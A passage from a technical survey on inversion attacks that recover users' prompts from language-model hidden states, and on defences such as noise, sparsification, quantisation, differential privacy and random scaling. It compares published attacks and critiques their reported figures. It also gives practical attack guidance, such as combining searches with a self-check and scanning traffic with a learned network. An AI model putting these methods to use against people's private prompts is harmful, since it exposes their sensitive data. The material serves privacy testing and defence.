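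Embedding Recovery works well on early layers, but at greater depth the gradients become enormous. Dong and colleagues measured magnitudes of about $10^{12}$ at layer 8 of Llama 2. Updates based on such gradients easily push an embedding far from any real token. Their second attack, Token Basis Selection, was designed to keep the gradients under control. It writes each embedding as a combination of basis vectors and limits its size:

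$$W = \tfrac{5}{\pi}\arctan(ZB)$$

Here $B$ contains 4,096 perpendicular vectors computed from the model's embedding table, and the attack adjusts the coefficients $Z$. The arctangent keeps every entry of $W$ between −2.5 and 2.5.

Dong and colleagues emphasise that this leaves about 30 times fewer numbers to adjust than the older method. But Embedding Recovery already adjusts only 4,096 numbers per token, and 4,096 perpendicular vectors can express any embedding of that width. The improvement must therefore come from the change of coordinates and the limit on size, not from a smaller search space.

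The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, mostly on 479 instructions of up to 63 tokens. The Embedding Recovery score at layer 16 comes from a separate sample of 200.

| Layer | Attack | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.22 | 52.61 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 87.86 | 6.05 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.61 | 48.23 |
| 16 | Embedding Recovery | 7.56 | – |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.13 | 31.73 |
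| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.32 | 27.35 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 55.97 | 3.97 |

At layer 8, Embedding Recovery had the higher F1 but recovered far fewer texts in full, because it got a few tokens wrong in nearly every text. For example, it turned the date "2/2/2017" into "två017". Both attacks recovered much less text in full than vocabulary matching did from early layers of other models. Depth can't be the main reason, since layer 2 is close to the input. The cause is more likely to be the optimisation than missing information.

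Joint optimisation is more useful for long prompts. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections and attacked them at layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With the best settings, Token Basis Selection had an F1 of 97.88 and 96.70 on the two medical collections, and above 92 on both coding collections. It recovered no prompt exactly. On the longest prompt, which had 4,112 tokens, the F1 was 86.88, so roughly 540 tokens were wrong or missing. Most of the text is still readable, and Dong and colleagues call the result nearly perfect.

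Many of the wrong tokens were similar to the right ones. In one prompt about a family dispute, the attack produced "boyfriend" instead of "friend". The token for "friend" was only the third closest to the recovered embedding. A reader might not notice such a mistake because the sentence still makes sense.

Token Basis Selection was very sensitive to its settings. On one coding dataset, its F1 score was 49.56 with a high learning rate and squared error as the distance measure. A lower learning rate and a cosine-based distance raised the score above 92.

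The choice of model mattered too. The attack recovered 50% and 64% of long coding prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming. Dong and colleagues suspect that a small difference in how Qwen2.5 computes attention explains this result, but they didn't test it. A larger model gave no protection. With the same settings, the attack's F1 on mental-health questions was 88.34 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 78.53 for the 8-billion-parameter one, though it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory on the larger model.

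### ActInv and its comparison with other attacks

ActInv, which Fan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is similar to Embedding Recovery. Both adjust all the embeddings together and look up the nearest tokens at the end. ActInv starts from randomly chosen rows of the embedding table, measures distance by cosine, and makes 2,000 adjustments.

Fan and colleagues tested it on ten models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, with the first five layers on the user's side. They used general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical questions averaging 112. Precision and recall were above 99% for nearly all the Qwen3 models. For the smallest Falcon3 model, precision was about 96% and recall about 92%, and both rose with model size in that family.

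The developers then compared ActInv with four other attacks on Qwen3-8B. These included Luo and colleagues' classifier and PIA, which, like ActInv, adjusts embeddings but uses a separate language model to help choose the tokens. Scores are the average of precision and recall on the general questions, with no defence.

| Attack | Prompts | Score | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' classifier | Full | 43.08 | 0.22 |
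| Token Basis Selection | Full | 88.32 | 7.43 |
| PIA | Full | 98.48 | 9.59 |
| ActInv | Full | 99.52 | 7.20 |
| SipIt | First 10% | 99.69 | 4.92 |
| ActInv | First 10% | 99.65 | 0.78 |

The 56-point gap between ActInv and the classifier is the clearest evidence in these studies that a learned attack can miss text that a search would find, but it probably overstates the usual difference between the two kinds of attack. The classifier did far better in Luo and colleagues' own tests on smaller models, and Jin and colleagues' network recovered nearly all tokens from models about as large as Qwen3-8B. A weak classifier may therefore explain much of the gap.

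The comparison with Dong and colleagues isn't quite fair either. They designed Token Basis Selection for deep layers and recommend Embedding Recovery for shallow ones, but Fan and colleagues used only Token Basis Selection, at the fifth layer. The comparison with SipIt used prompts averaging fewer than four tokens, because SipIt was slow. The two attacks scored nearly the same on these prompts, but that provides little evidence about longer ones.

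ActInv may have recovered fewer than 99.52% of prompts in full, despite its score of 99.52. If each token had an independent 0.48% chance of being wrong, about one in six 36-token prompts would contain a mistake.

Fan and colleagues argue that, under idealised conditions, the injectivity theorem would guarantee perfect reconstruction once the distance reached zero. However, the theorem covers only prompts made of real tokens. ActInv searches all possible vectors, including many that correspond to no token, and the theorem doesn't rule out one of those producing the same states. The optimisation could also stop before reaching the right answer. ActInv's high scores are good evidence that it works on early layers, but it lacks SipIt's guarantee.

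Its performance on deep layers is unknown. The only test of depth covered two to seven layers of the smallest Qwen3 model, with half the values in each state set to zero. Precision on the general questions fell from 99.8% to 77.7%.

### How long the attacks take

Fan and colleagues give inconsistent running times for ActInv. They write that 100 adjustments take 0.2012 seconds per token, and that a 100-token prompt would therefore take about 20 seconds for 1,000 adjustments and 40 seconds for 2,000. At that rate the correct figures are

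$$0.2012 \times 10 \times 100 \approx 201 \text{ seconds}$$

and about 402 seconds, ten times what they state.

Their comparison table gives even longer times. At the stated rate, 2,000 adjustments on a 36-token prompt would take about 2.4 minutes, but the table lists 7.20 minutes. The time for the shortened prompts is also about three times what the rate implies. Both table entries work out to 12 to 13 seconds per token, and because they agree, they are the better guide for Qwen3-8B. The stated rate may come from a smaller model.

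The next table puts the published times on a common scale. The hardware varied, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Attack | Model | Seconds per token | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SipIt | GPT-2 Small | 1.4 | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| SipIt | GPT-2 Small | 0.65 | Słowikowski and Majewski |
| SipIt | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 55 | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| SipIt | Qwen3-8B | About 82 | Fan and colleagues |
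| SipIt | Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters | 61 to 161 | Jin and colleagues |
| Vocabulary matching | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B | About 2.4 | Thomas and colleagues |
| ActInv | Qwen3-8B | 12 | Fan and colleagues |

SipIt takes about a minute or more per token on models with around 8 billion parameters. Vocabulary matching seems much faster than SipIt on ordinary text. It may also be faster than ActInv, but nobody has compared those two on the same machine. Fan and colleagues attribute ActInv's speed to optimising all positions together, since a sequential search has to run the model repeatedly on a longer and longer prefix. But an attacker can store the keys and values of the tokens they have recovered, as Thomas and colleagues do, and compute only the new position.

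None of these times would stop a determined attacker. At 12 seconds per token, recovering a 500-token medical question would take about 100 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But at these speeds, it would be expensive to recover every message that passes through a busy service.

### Which tokens the attacks get wrong

In a July 2026 study, Słowikowski and Majewski examined how optimisation fails. They tried to recover ten-token passages from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method works from left to right, like SipIt, but it adjusts the vector for each position until the vector settles, and only then tests the nearest tokens.

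With its standard settings, the method recovered 73% of the same 100 passages exactly. With the most thorough settings, which allow twice as many adjustments and test up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000, it recovered 96%. When the method chose the wrong token, the right one was usually still close to the recovered vector. More adjustments alone didn't help with these errors, but testing more nearby tokens corrected most of them.

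Of 542 wrong choices, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, and the most frequent errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a tiny error is enough to select a neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive embeddings. If that holds generally, the most sensitive parts of a text are the easiest to recover.

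The error counts alone are weak evidence for this. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space before a word to the word itself, so most tokens in ordinary English begin with a space. "The" is also so common that an attack has more chances to get it wrong than any other word. Error rates for each kind of token would be more convincing. Dong and colleagues also found mistakes on words that matter, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". A user can't safely assume that names will be recovered or that they will be lost.

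### Checking the answer without the original

An attacker who has the weights can tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original text. They run the recovered tokens $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_t$ through the model and add up the squared differences from the observed states:

$$D_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert h_i(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_i) - h_i \big\rVert^2$$

When Słowikowski and Majewski did this, $D_t$ stayed around $10^{-11}$ for texts they had recovered exactly. When a text had a wrong token, $D_t$ jumped at that position, so the first jump shows where the first error is. It then kept rising because the mistake affected every later state, and by the end of the passage it was about ten orders of magnitude higher than for the correct text.

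The gap may be smaller in practice, because these tests used GPT-2 at full numerical precision on matching hardware, while Thomas and colleagues had to allow for differences between runs. Even so, a token that passes such a check is very likely to be right, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with nearly identical states.

Słowikowski and Majewski present this check as an advantage of their method over SipIt, which stops as soon as a token matches. But SipIt accepts a token only if it reproduces the observed state, so it performs an equivalent test at every step. The check can also be applied to text from any other source, including a learned attack. An attacker without the weights could run it if they can submit the recovered text and see the states it produces.

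An attacker could also use the check to combine the attacks. They would run ActInv or Token Basis Selection on a long prompt, find the first position where the states disagree, try the nearest tokens there until one matches, and then move on to the next disagreement. In the "boyfriend" example, the right word would have been the third candidate. PIDI and RASR already use a related strategy, starting from a learned guess and refining it with whatever weights the attacker has. Nobody has reported trying the combined attack on Dong and colleagues' 4,112-token prompt, but it could probably correct many of the remaining errors.

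### When to use each attack in a test

A tester should start with a token-by-token search if the outside party has the weights and receives a state for every position. The search should recover close to 100% of the text from undefended states, and a much lower score probably means the tester has made a mistake, such as using the wrong layer or too strict a tolerance. Vocabulary matching is faster for ordinary prose, while SipIt suits passwords, codes and other text that a language model can't predict. A few dozen short prompts are enough to show whether the text can be recovered in principle.

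For prompts of hundreds or thousands of tokens, joint optimisation is more practical. ActInv or Embedding Recovery suits cases where the user runs only a few layers, and Token Basis Selection suits those where the outside party sees only deeper ones. The tester should try several learning rates and distance measures, then use the self-check to find and correct errors. Otherwise the score may reflect poor settings more than the system's privacy.

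A learned attack is the right way to test the risk from an outside party that lacks the model's weights or has only those of a related model. When Dong and colleagues had only an imitation of the victim's model, their search recovered much less than their T5 model did. A learned attack is also the right way to test the risk of mass surveillance, even by a provider with all the weights. Jin and colleagues' network was thousands of times faster than SipIt, so an operator could scan all traffic with a similar network and run slower searches only on the messages that look interesting.

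If the outside party sees only one state per text, these searches do not apply, and the tester should use the methods for single text embeddings. A low score would then be weaker evidence of safety, because the theorem shows that the state still uniquely determines the prompt, so a better method may recover it.

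## Defence by noise, sparsification and quantisation

The defence that needs the least computation is to distort the hidden state slightly before it leaves the user's device. Fan and colleagues timed noise and sparsification on a consumer graphics card, and each took about one second per 1,000 tokens. The methods below work only if the distortion keeps an attacker from recovering the text but still lets the server's layers produce a good answer.

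| Method | What the user does to each value in the state |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ |
| Laplace noise | Adds a random number from a more sharply peaked curve, scaled to meet a formal privacy guarantee |
| Sparsification | Sets the value to zero if it is among the smallest, ignoring its sign |
| Dropout | Sets the value to zero with probability $p$, and otherwise divides it by $1-p$ |
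| Quantisation | Stores the value, or the model weights that produced it, with fewer bits |

### Why small noise fails

Suppose an attacker with the weights has narrowed a token down to "asthma" or "diabetes". They compute the state for each guess, $h$ and $h'$, which lie a distance $D$ apart. The user's true state is $h$, but the attacker receives $h + e$, where $e$ is the noise. If they pick the closer candidate, they are wrong when

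$$\lVert h + e - h' \rVert^2 < \lVert e \rVert^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e \cdot \frac{h' - h}{D} > \frac{D}{2}$$

Only the part of the noise that lies along the line between the two candidates matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $s$, whether the state has 10 values or 4,096, so

$$P(\text{wrong}) = Q\!\left(\frac{D}{2s}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds $z$. The rest of the noise moves the received state away from both candidates equally. The table gives the results for $D = 1$ and states of 4,096 values, where the whole noise vector has a typical length of $64s$.

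| Noise $s$ | Length of the noise vector | Chance of choosing the wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.00003% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 64 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 128 | 40.1% |

At $s = 0.1$, the noise vector is more than six times as long as the distance between the candidates, yet the attacker picks the wrong one only about three times in ten million.

The guarantee that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for SipIt covers much less noise. It limits the total length of the noise to $D/2$, which here means $s$ below about 0.008. The limit is this low because it has to cover the worst case, in which all the noise points at the wrong candidate, and random noise in thousands of dimensions almost never does that. A defender who chose $s = 0.1$ because it is well outside the guarantee would get almost no protection.

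A real attacker has more than two candidates. The chance that any wrong token is closer to the noisy state than the correct one is at most the sum of the chances for each wrong token. With 128,000 wrong tokens all at distance 1, that sum is only 3.7% at $s = 0.1$. At $s = 0.25$ the sum exceeds 100%, so it gives no useful bound. But the attacker can rule out tokens that don't fit the sentence, and use later states, which depend on the same token. If the user sends the same text $n$ times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the copies, which divides $s$ by $\sqrt{n}$.

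Stronger noise can also make the model's answers less useful. When two candidates are equally likely and the noise is Gaussian, no method of distinguishing them beats picking the one whose original state is closer to the noisy state. The server's layers receive the same noisy state, so if the attacker can't distinguish "asthma" from "diabetes", neither can the model giving the advice. Noise can therefore hide a detail without making the answer worse only if the answer doesn't depend on that detail. Some defences exploit this by adding noise in chosen directions.

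### Gaussian noise in tests

Fan and colleagues ran ActInv on noisy states from the fifth layer. They also asked GPT-4o to score the model's answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. These are the results on general questions, with ActInv's precision in percent and the average answer score:

| Noise variance | Qwen3-0.6B, precision | Qwen3-0.6B, answers | Falcon3-1B, precision | Falcon3-1B, answers |
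|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8 | 3.16 | 96.4 | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.4 | 3.07 | 95.8 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 2.64 | 95.6 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.54 | 78.7 | 0.53 |

In one example at a variance of 1, a user asked why some people enjoy being scared, and the model replied about the expected profit from an investment. At that variance, Falcon3's answers are as bad as Qwen3's, but the attacker still gets nearly four in five tokens right. The same variance can affect two models very differently because the distances between their states differ, so a noise level that worked on one model is a poor guide to another.

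The test included no variances between 0.1 and 1, the range in which Qwen3's protection goes from almost none to almost complete. A setting in that range may be usable, although answer scores had already fallen by half a point at 0.1. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model behaved similarly, with precision of 96.9% at a variance of 0.1 and 8.7% at 1.

SipIt was as robust to noise as ActInv. On shortened prompts to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, noise at the 0.1 level lowered the average of precision and recall from about 99.7 to 90.6 for both attacks.

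### Zeroing and rounding

Sparsification alters a state less than the percentage of values zeroed suggests, because it keeps the largest values. If a state's values followed a bell curve, zeroing the smallest half would leave 93% of the vector's squared length and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Zeroing the smallest 90% would still leave a similarity of 0.66.

On Qwen3-0.6B, ActInv's precision was 92.9% when Fan and colleagues zeroed half the values, 69.6% when they zeroed 70% and 27.8% when they zeroed 90%. They call the loss up to 70% modest, but it is a drop of 30 points. The model's answers also got worse, with the average score falling from 3.13 with 10% of the values zeroed to 1.62 with 90% zeroed. The 1.62 average overstates their quality, because style still scored 3.48 out of 4 while accuracy had fallen to 0.07, meaning the answers were fluent but almost entirely wrong.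 Zeroing 90% protected the 30-billion-parameter model less, with a precision of 45.8% on general questions and 53.7% on medical ones.

A better attack could probably recover much more, because sparsification leaves the surviving values unchanged. Setting 90% of a 4,096-value state to zero leaves about 410 values, which should be plenty to pick one token out of 128,000. An attacker with the weights can compare each guess with the received state on those values alone. Fan and colleagues argue that ActInv already adapts in this way, since cosine similarity ignores positions where the received state is zero. Those positions do drop out of the dot product, but they still count towards the length of the guessed state, which affects the score. A token-by-token search that compared only the surviving values would be a stronger test. Fan and colleagues ran SipIt against noise but not against sparsification.

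Dropout has the same weakness. The attacker can see which values are zero, and can undo the division by $1-p$ in the others.

Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so an attacker with the weights can round the hidden state of each candidate token the same way and look for an exact match. Rounding hides a token only if another candidate rounds to the same vector. Running the model with quantised weights doesn't help either, because the attacker can quantise their own copy.

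SipIt's perfect scores on models with 4-bit weights support this. Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the smallest distance between the last-layer states of different prompts, and found that quantisation did not reduce it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 1.27 at full precision, 2.28 with 4-bit weights and 6.60 with 8-bit weights. (Another of their tables gives 0.62 for the unquantised model.) They write that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance, but in this comparison that is true for all three models with 8-bit weights and only one of the three with 4-bit weights.

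### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input. A randomised method $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two neighbouring inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. In the original use of differential privacy, neighbouring inputs are databases that differ in one person's record, so a published statistic barely reveals whether any particular person was included. This does little for a single prompt, where all the data may concern one person. Prompt defences therefore use local differential privacy, in which the user adds the noise before sending anything and neighbouring inputs are any two texts, or any two tokens, that the user might have sent.

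The guarantee limits how far the output can shift an attacker's beliefs. An attacker who thought "asthma" and "diabetes" equally likely before seeing the output can become at most 73% sure of the right one when $\varepsilon = 1$, 99.3% when $\varepsilon = 5$ and 99.995% when $\varepsilon = 10$. These limits hold even for an attacker who knows about the defence and has unlimited computing power.

The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from guessing well without the vectors, such as guessing "asthma" because the message went to an asthma clinic. The guarantee also weakens as the user sends more. If it protects single tokens, the limit for a 100-token prompt can be as high as $100\varepsilon$, and sending the prompt again with fresh noise doubles that limit.

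With local differential privacy for whole texts, two completely different prompts must produce similar outputs, which leaves the server little to work with. The distance-based variant, $d_\chi$-privacy, relaxes this:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\eta \, d(x, x')} \, \Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

Here $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the inputs, usually between two token embeddings. The variant hides which of several similar words the user wrote, but makes it much less difficult to distinguish words with distant embeddings. If a user's device replaced "asthma" with "bronchitis", the server would still learn that the message was about a lung problem.

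*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can apply noise to text. The user's device adds noise with a random direction and length to a token's embedding, then sends the token whose embedding is closest to the result. For an embedding of $n$ values, the average length of the noise is $n/\eta$.

In high dimensions, this guarantee is almost meaningless at the noise levels a model might tolerate. In the earlier example with 4,096 values, noise of length 32 made a two-way choice wrong 16% of the time. Distance-based noise of that average length has $\eta = 128$, so the limit for two tokens at distance 1 is $e^{128}$, or about $10^{55}$. Lowering the limit to $e^1$ would require noise with an average length of 4,096. Noise of average length 32 may still hinder real attacks, but users would have to rely on tests rather than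 on the guarantee.

### Four defences on a middle layer

Dong and colleagues tested four defences on the states from layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used their T5 translation model to try to recover questions about mental health from these states. They measured how the defences affected the Llama model's performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

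| Defence | Setting | MMLU accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | F1 of 88.8 |
| Quantised weights | 8-bit | 65% | F1 of 88.8 |
| Quantised weights | 4-bit | 62% | F1 of 88.6 |
| Dropout | 70% or more | Close to 25% | Similarity of meaning above 70 |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | $s = 0.01$ | Below 40% | Almost unchanged |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | $s = 0.05$ or more | Close to 25% | Attack fails |
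| Laplace noise on the states | $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ | Slightly reduced | As good as with no defence |

No setting both protected the text and kept the model useful. The dropout result is less alarming than it looks, because the attack may have missed more than half the words at that setting. Elsewhere in the paper, a similarity of 72 came with an F1 of only 43. However, the model was already useless at that dropout setting.

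The Laplace result is weak evidence about differential privacy itself, because a limit of $e^{5000}$ is too loose to guarantee any privacy. For this test, Dong and colleagues clipped the values at 200, so one value could change by at most 400. The standard formula divides that by $\varepsilon$ to get the scale of the noise, here 0.08. They print the fraction upside down, but their results change with $\varepsilon$ in the usual direction. They probably clipped each value separately, in which case this $\varepsilon$ covers only one of the 4,096 values in a state, and the guarantee for a whole state would be thousands of times weaker.

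Dong and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the T5 model on protected states. If they didn't, an attacker who did might do even better, especially against the strongest noise. Token Basis Selection, by contrast, recovered nothing meaningful even with the weakest Laplace noise tested.

### Noise on stored text embeddings

Noise looked more promising for text embeddings, because search only needs similar passages to stay roughly in the right order. Seputis and colleagues write the defence as

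$$\phi_{\text{noisy}}(x) = \phi(x) + \lambda \epsilon$$

where each entry of $\epsilon$ is a standard Gaussian number. When Morris and colleagues proposed it in 2023, a noise level $\lambda$ of 0.01 reduced search quality by only 2%, averaged over 15 retrieval tasks, while vec2text's BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. They also report that search was unaffected at a level of 0.1. This must be a misprint, probably for 0.001, because they say that any noise above 0.01 severely damaged search.

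Morris and colleagues warned that an attacker might overcome the noise by training on noisy vectors, and the two-candidate formula shows why. For embeddings of 768 values with a length of 1, the noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ has a length of about 0.28, and the noisy vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true one. This is enough to disrupt Vec2text, which relies on a correct draft matching its target almost perfectly. But two embeddings with a similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, so an attacker who simply chose whichever was closer to the noisy vector would be wrong with probability $Q(0.14/0.02)$, or about one in a trillion.

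Morris and colleagues showed that noise stops the original vec2text, but results from later attacks mean we can't conclude that it protects a database. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, noise at levels of 0.001 and 0.01 left the attack's F1 intact, while a level of 0.1 ruined search and only roughly halved the F1. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* reports promising results even for an attacker who never sees a clean embedding.

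### The "no free lunch" theorem

Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that every defence of this kind involves a trade-off between privacy and utility. They consider a user who sends a randomly altered prompt to a commercial model. They define privacy leakage $\varepsilon_p$ as how much more an attacker recovers from the altered prompt than from an unrelated one, and utility loss $\varepsilon_u$ as how much worse the model performs on altered prompts than on the originals.

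Let $P$, $\tilde{P}$ and $\breve{P}$ be the distributions of the embeddings of original, altered and unrelated prompts. The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The proof first establishes two bounds:

$$\varepsilon_p \ge C_1 \, \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{P}, \breve{P}), \qquad \varepsilon_u \ge C_2 \, \mathrm{TV}(P, \tilde{P})$$

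The first means that altered prompts leak if they are distinguishable from unrelated ones, and the second that moving them away from the originals makes the answers worse. The two distances must add up to at least the direct distance from $P$ to $\breve{P}$, so

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}\,\varepsilon_p + \varepsilon_u \ge C_2 \, \mathrm{TV}(P, \breve{P})$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the defence. If it is above zero, no defence can bring both leakage and utility loss to zero.

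The result relies on four assumptions:

- The attacker recovers more from any altered prompt than from an unrelated one, by at least a fixed fraction. (The printed symbols are ambiguous, but this is the most sensible reading.)
- Enough of the altered prompts give noticeably worse results than the best possible prompt.
- Distances between prompts match distances between their encodings, up to a constant factor.
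- The attacker's total error over $I$ rounds of optimisation grows like $I^p$. Zhang and colleagues give $p = 1/2$ for two common optimisers, which means that the average error shrinks with more rounds.

The first two assumptions, that altered prompts leak and that altering prompts usually does harm, already contain much of the conclusion. The fourth assumption is doubtful, because the usual error bounds for those optimisers apply to convex problems, which have no false minima, and inverting a language model isn't a convex problem. The theorem also gives no practical estimate of the trade-off, because nobody knows the constants for a real model. If they are small, a defence could do almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues exclude encryption from their setting, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

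Their experiment only weakly supports this. They used an existing method, InferDPT, to alter 50-token news extracts at 24 privacy levels, and asked GPT-3.5 to recover the originals. Utility loss fell as leakage rose, but every leakage score they plot is below about 0.01 on a scale that runs to 1. At the strongest privacy levels, GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing. They acknowledge that a purpose-built attack could recover more.

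The earlier argument about "asthma" and "diabetes" is a simpler case for a trade-off. If the server can't distinguish two prompts, it has to treat them the same way. This limits only what the server does on its own, so a user's device can still improve the result with information the server never receives.

*Split-and-Denoise* (2023) is an early design based on this idea. The user's device looks up the token embeddings, adds noise to satisfy local differential privacy, and sends them to a server, which runs the model without retraining it and returns the output vectors. A small network on the device then uses the original text and the known noise to remove some of the noise's effects. InferDPT works similarly but alters the text itself. A small local model reads the original document and the remote model's reply to the altered version, then writes the final answer. Both designs require a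 user device that can do a useful part of the task itself.

### Random scaling with quantised layers

In *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ye, Luo and colleagues propose a newer defence that avoids adding noise to the embeddings. They first show that such noise has to be large, because token embeddings are so far apart that moderate noise rarely brings one closer to a different token. They mixed the embeddings of up to eight tokens in random proportions, 10,000 times for each number of tokens, and found that the token nearest to each mixture was almost always one of those they had mixed.

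In their defence, the user's device runs the first ten layers. After each of the first nine, it divides every token's state by a new random number between 1 and $1 + \gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.5 depending on the model. After the tenth, it multiplies all the states by a constant to compensate. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so the divisions hardly change what the layer adds to the state. But the original embedding makes up a smaller part of the state after each layer. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the setting for Llama 3 8B, the nine divisions shrink the embedding's contribution by a factor of about 2.3 on average.

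Quantisation reduces the memory the ten layers need on the user's device, from 4.06 to 1.02 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B, but it isn't part of the protection here. The table shows that model's accuracy, in percent, with this defence and two simpler ones.

| Defence | Maths problems | Programming | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 55.5 | 84.3 |
| Random scaling | 72.6 | 51.2 | 83.0 |
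| Random scaling, 8-bit user layers | 73.2 | 50.0 | 82.7 |
| Random scaling, 4-bit user layers | 70.7 | 47.6 | 81.1 |
| Noise on the embeddings | 2.0 | 0 | 56.6 |
| Replacing each token with its nearest neighbour | 5.5 | 0 | 76.5 |

Random scaling lowered this model's maths score by about five points. The embedding noise made the model useless for maths and code and, according to Ye and colleagues, gave almost no protection. Other models lost more with 4-bit layers. Phi-3, for example, fell from 91.1% to 78.1% on the maths problems.

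The privacy results are less convincing. A gradient search on the scaled states of Llama 3 8B had a ROUGE-1 of 0.45, compared with 0.91 in an undefended test at the same depth. Ye and colleagues set $\gamma$ to keep ROUGE-1 below 0.5, which they treat as private. But one of their examples, which scored 0.53, still shows that the text is about a motor-racing museum in Indianapolis and a nearby golf course. Mistral and Phi-3 scored 0.48 and 0.49 with the defence, so their users might have little more protection than in that example.

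Ye and colleagues also argue that nobody could guess the random scales. An attacker may not need to, because each token adds only nine unknown scales, while its state provides 4,096 values to match. The attacker could search for the scales and embeddings together, or train an attack model on scaled states, which anyone with the weights can produce in any quantity. The defence needs to withstand both attacks before users can rely on it.

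## Defence by calibrated and trained transformations

Several newer defences are designed around how each change to a hidden state affects the attacker or the server, which noise and ordinary sparsification do not account for. Some follow a rule or calculate the change for each prompt, while others train small networks to make it.

### Mixing and dropping frequencies

Wan and colleagues proposed an early defence of this kind alongside Embed Parrot, adapting an idea from privacy methods for face recognition. It has three steps:

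1. A discrete cosine transform rewrites a vector as a sum of waves, with one number for each frequency.
2. A binary "overlap matrix" mixes some of the frequencies and drops the rest.
3. The inverse transform turns the result back into an ordinary vector.

To build the matrices, the user shuffles the list of frequencies and splits it into $K$ groups. Each group defines one matrix, and the user picks a matrix at random. The matrix replaces each frequency in its group, except the last, with the sum of that frequency and the next one in the group. It sets all other frequencies to zero.

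The printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit together. The most natural reading is to transform each token's vector $e$ separately:

$$e' = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(e)\, O\big)$$

where $O$ is the overlap matrix. Take the vector (4, 2, 0, 2), whose four frequencies, in the usual scaling, are 4, 1.85, 2 and −0.77. Suppose the chosen group lists the first, third and second frequencies in that order. The first becomes 4 + 2 = 6, the third becomes 2 + 1.85 = 3.85, and the other two become zero. The inverse transform then gives (4.92, 1.08, 1.08, 4.92). Two numbers are now enough to describe the whole vector, and the fourth frequency is gone.

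The cosine transform adds no protection by itself, because anyone can reverse it. It is useful for photographs because neighbouring pixels are related, which lets it separate smooth shading from fine detail, but neighbouring numbers in a hidden state are not related in this way. Any protection therefore comes from the overlap matrix.

| Model | Layer transformed | ROUGE-1 | F1 | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
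|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0 | 8.96 | 3.21 | 5.44 | 8.85 |
| Llama2-7B | 30 | 16.48 | 10.19 | 5.44 | 9.13 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0 | 61.58 | 43.23 | 6.17 | 9.00 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 28 | 26.98 | 18.78 | 6.17 | 10.26 |

The defence cut Embed Parrot's ROUGE-1 at layer 30 of Llama2-7B from about 66 to 16.48. It also made the model much worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose from 5.44 to 9.13, which means that the model's typical probability for the correct token fell from 18% to 11%. At layer 0 of ChatGLM-6B, the defence degraded the model by a similar amount but left most of the text recoverable.

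Wan and colleagues don't report retraining Embed Parrot on transformed vectors, so the low scores don't show that the defence would withstand an adaptive attack. Retraining should be feasible, because the user saves and reuses the matrices. With two groups, a Llama2-7B state would still contain 2,047 mixed frequencies, which should be plenty to identify one token out of 32,000.

The paper doesn't give $K$ or say whether the model was fine-tuned to work with the transformation. If the frequencies are unrelated and similar in size, the transformed vector's cosine similarity with the original is only about 0.71 for one group and 0.5 for two. The perplexity rose surprisingly little for such a large change.

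### Choosing the most misleading change

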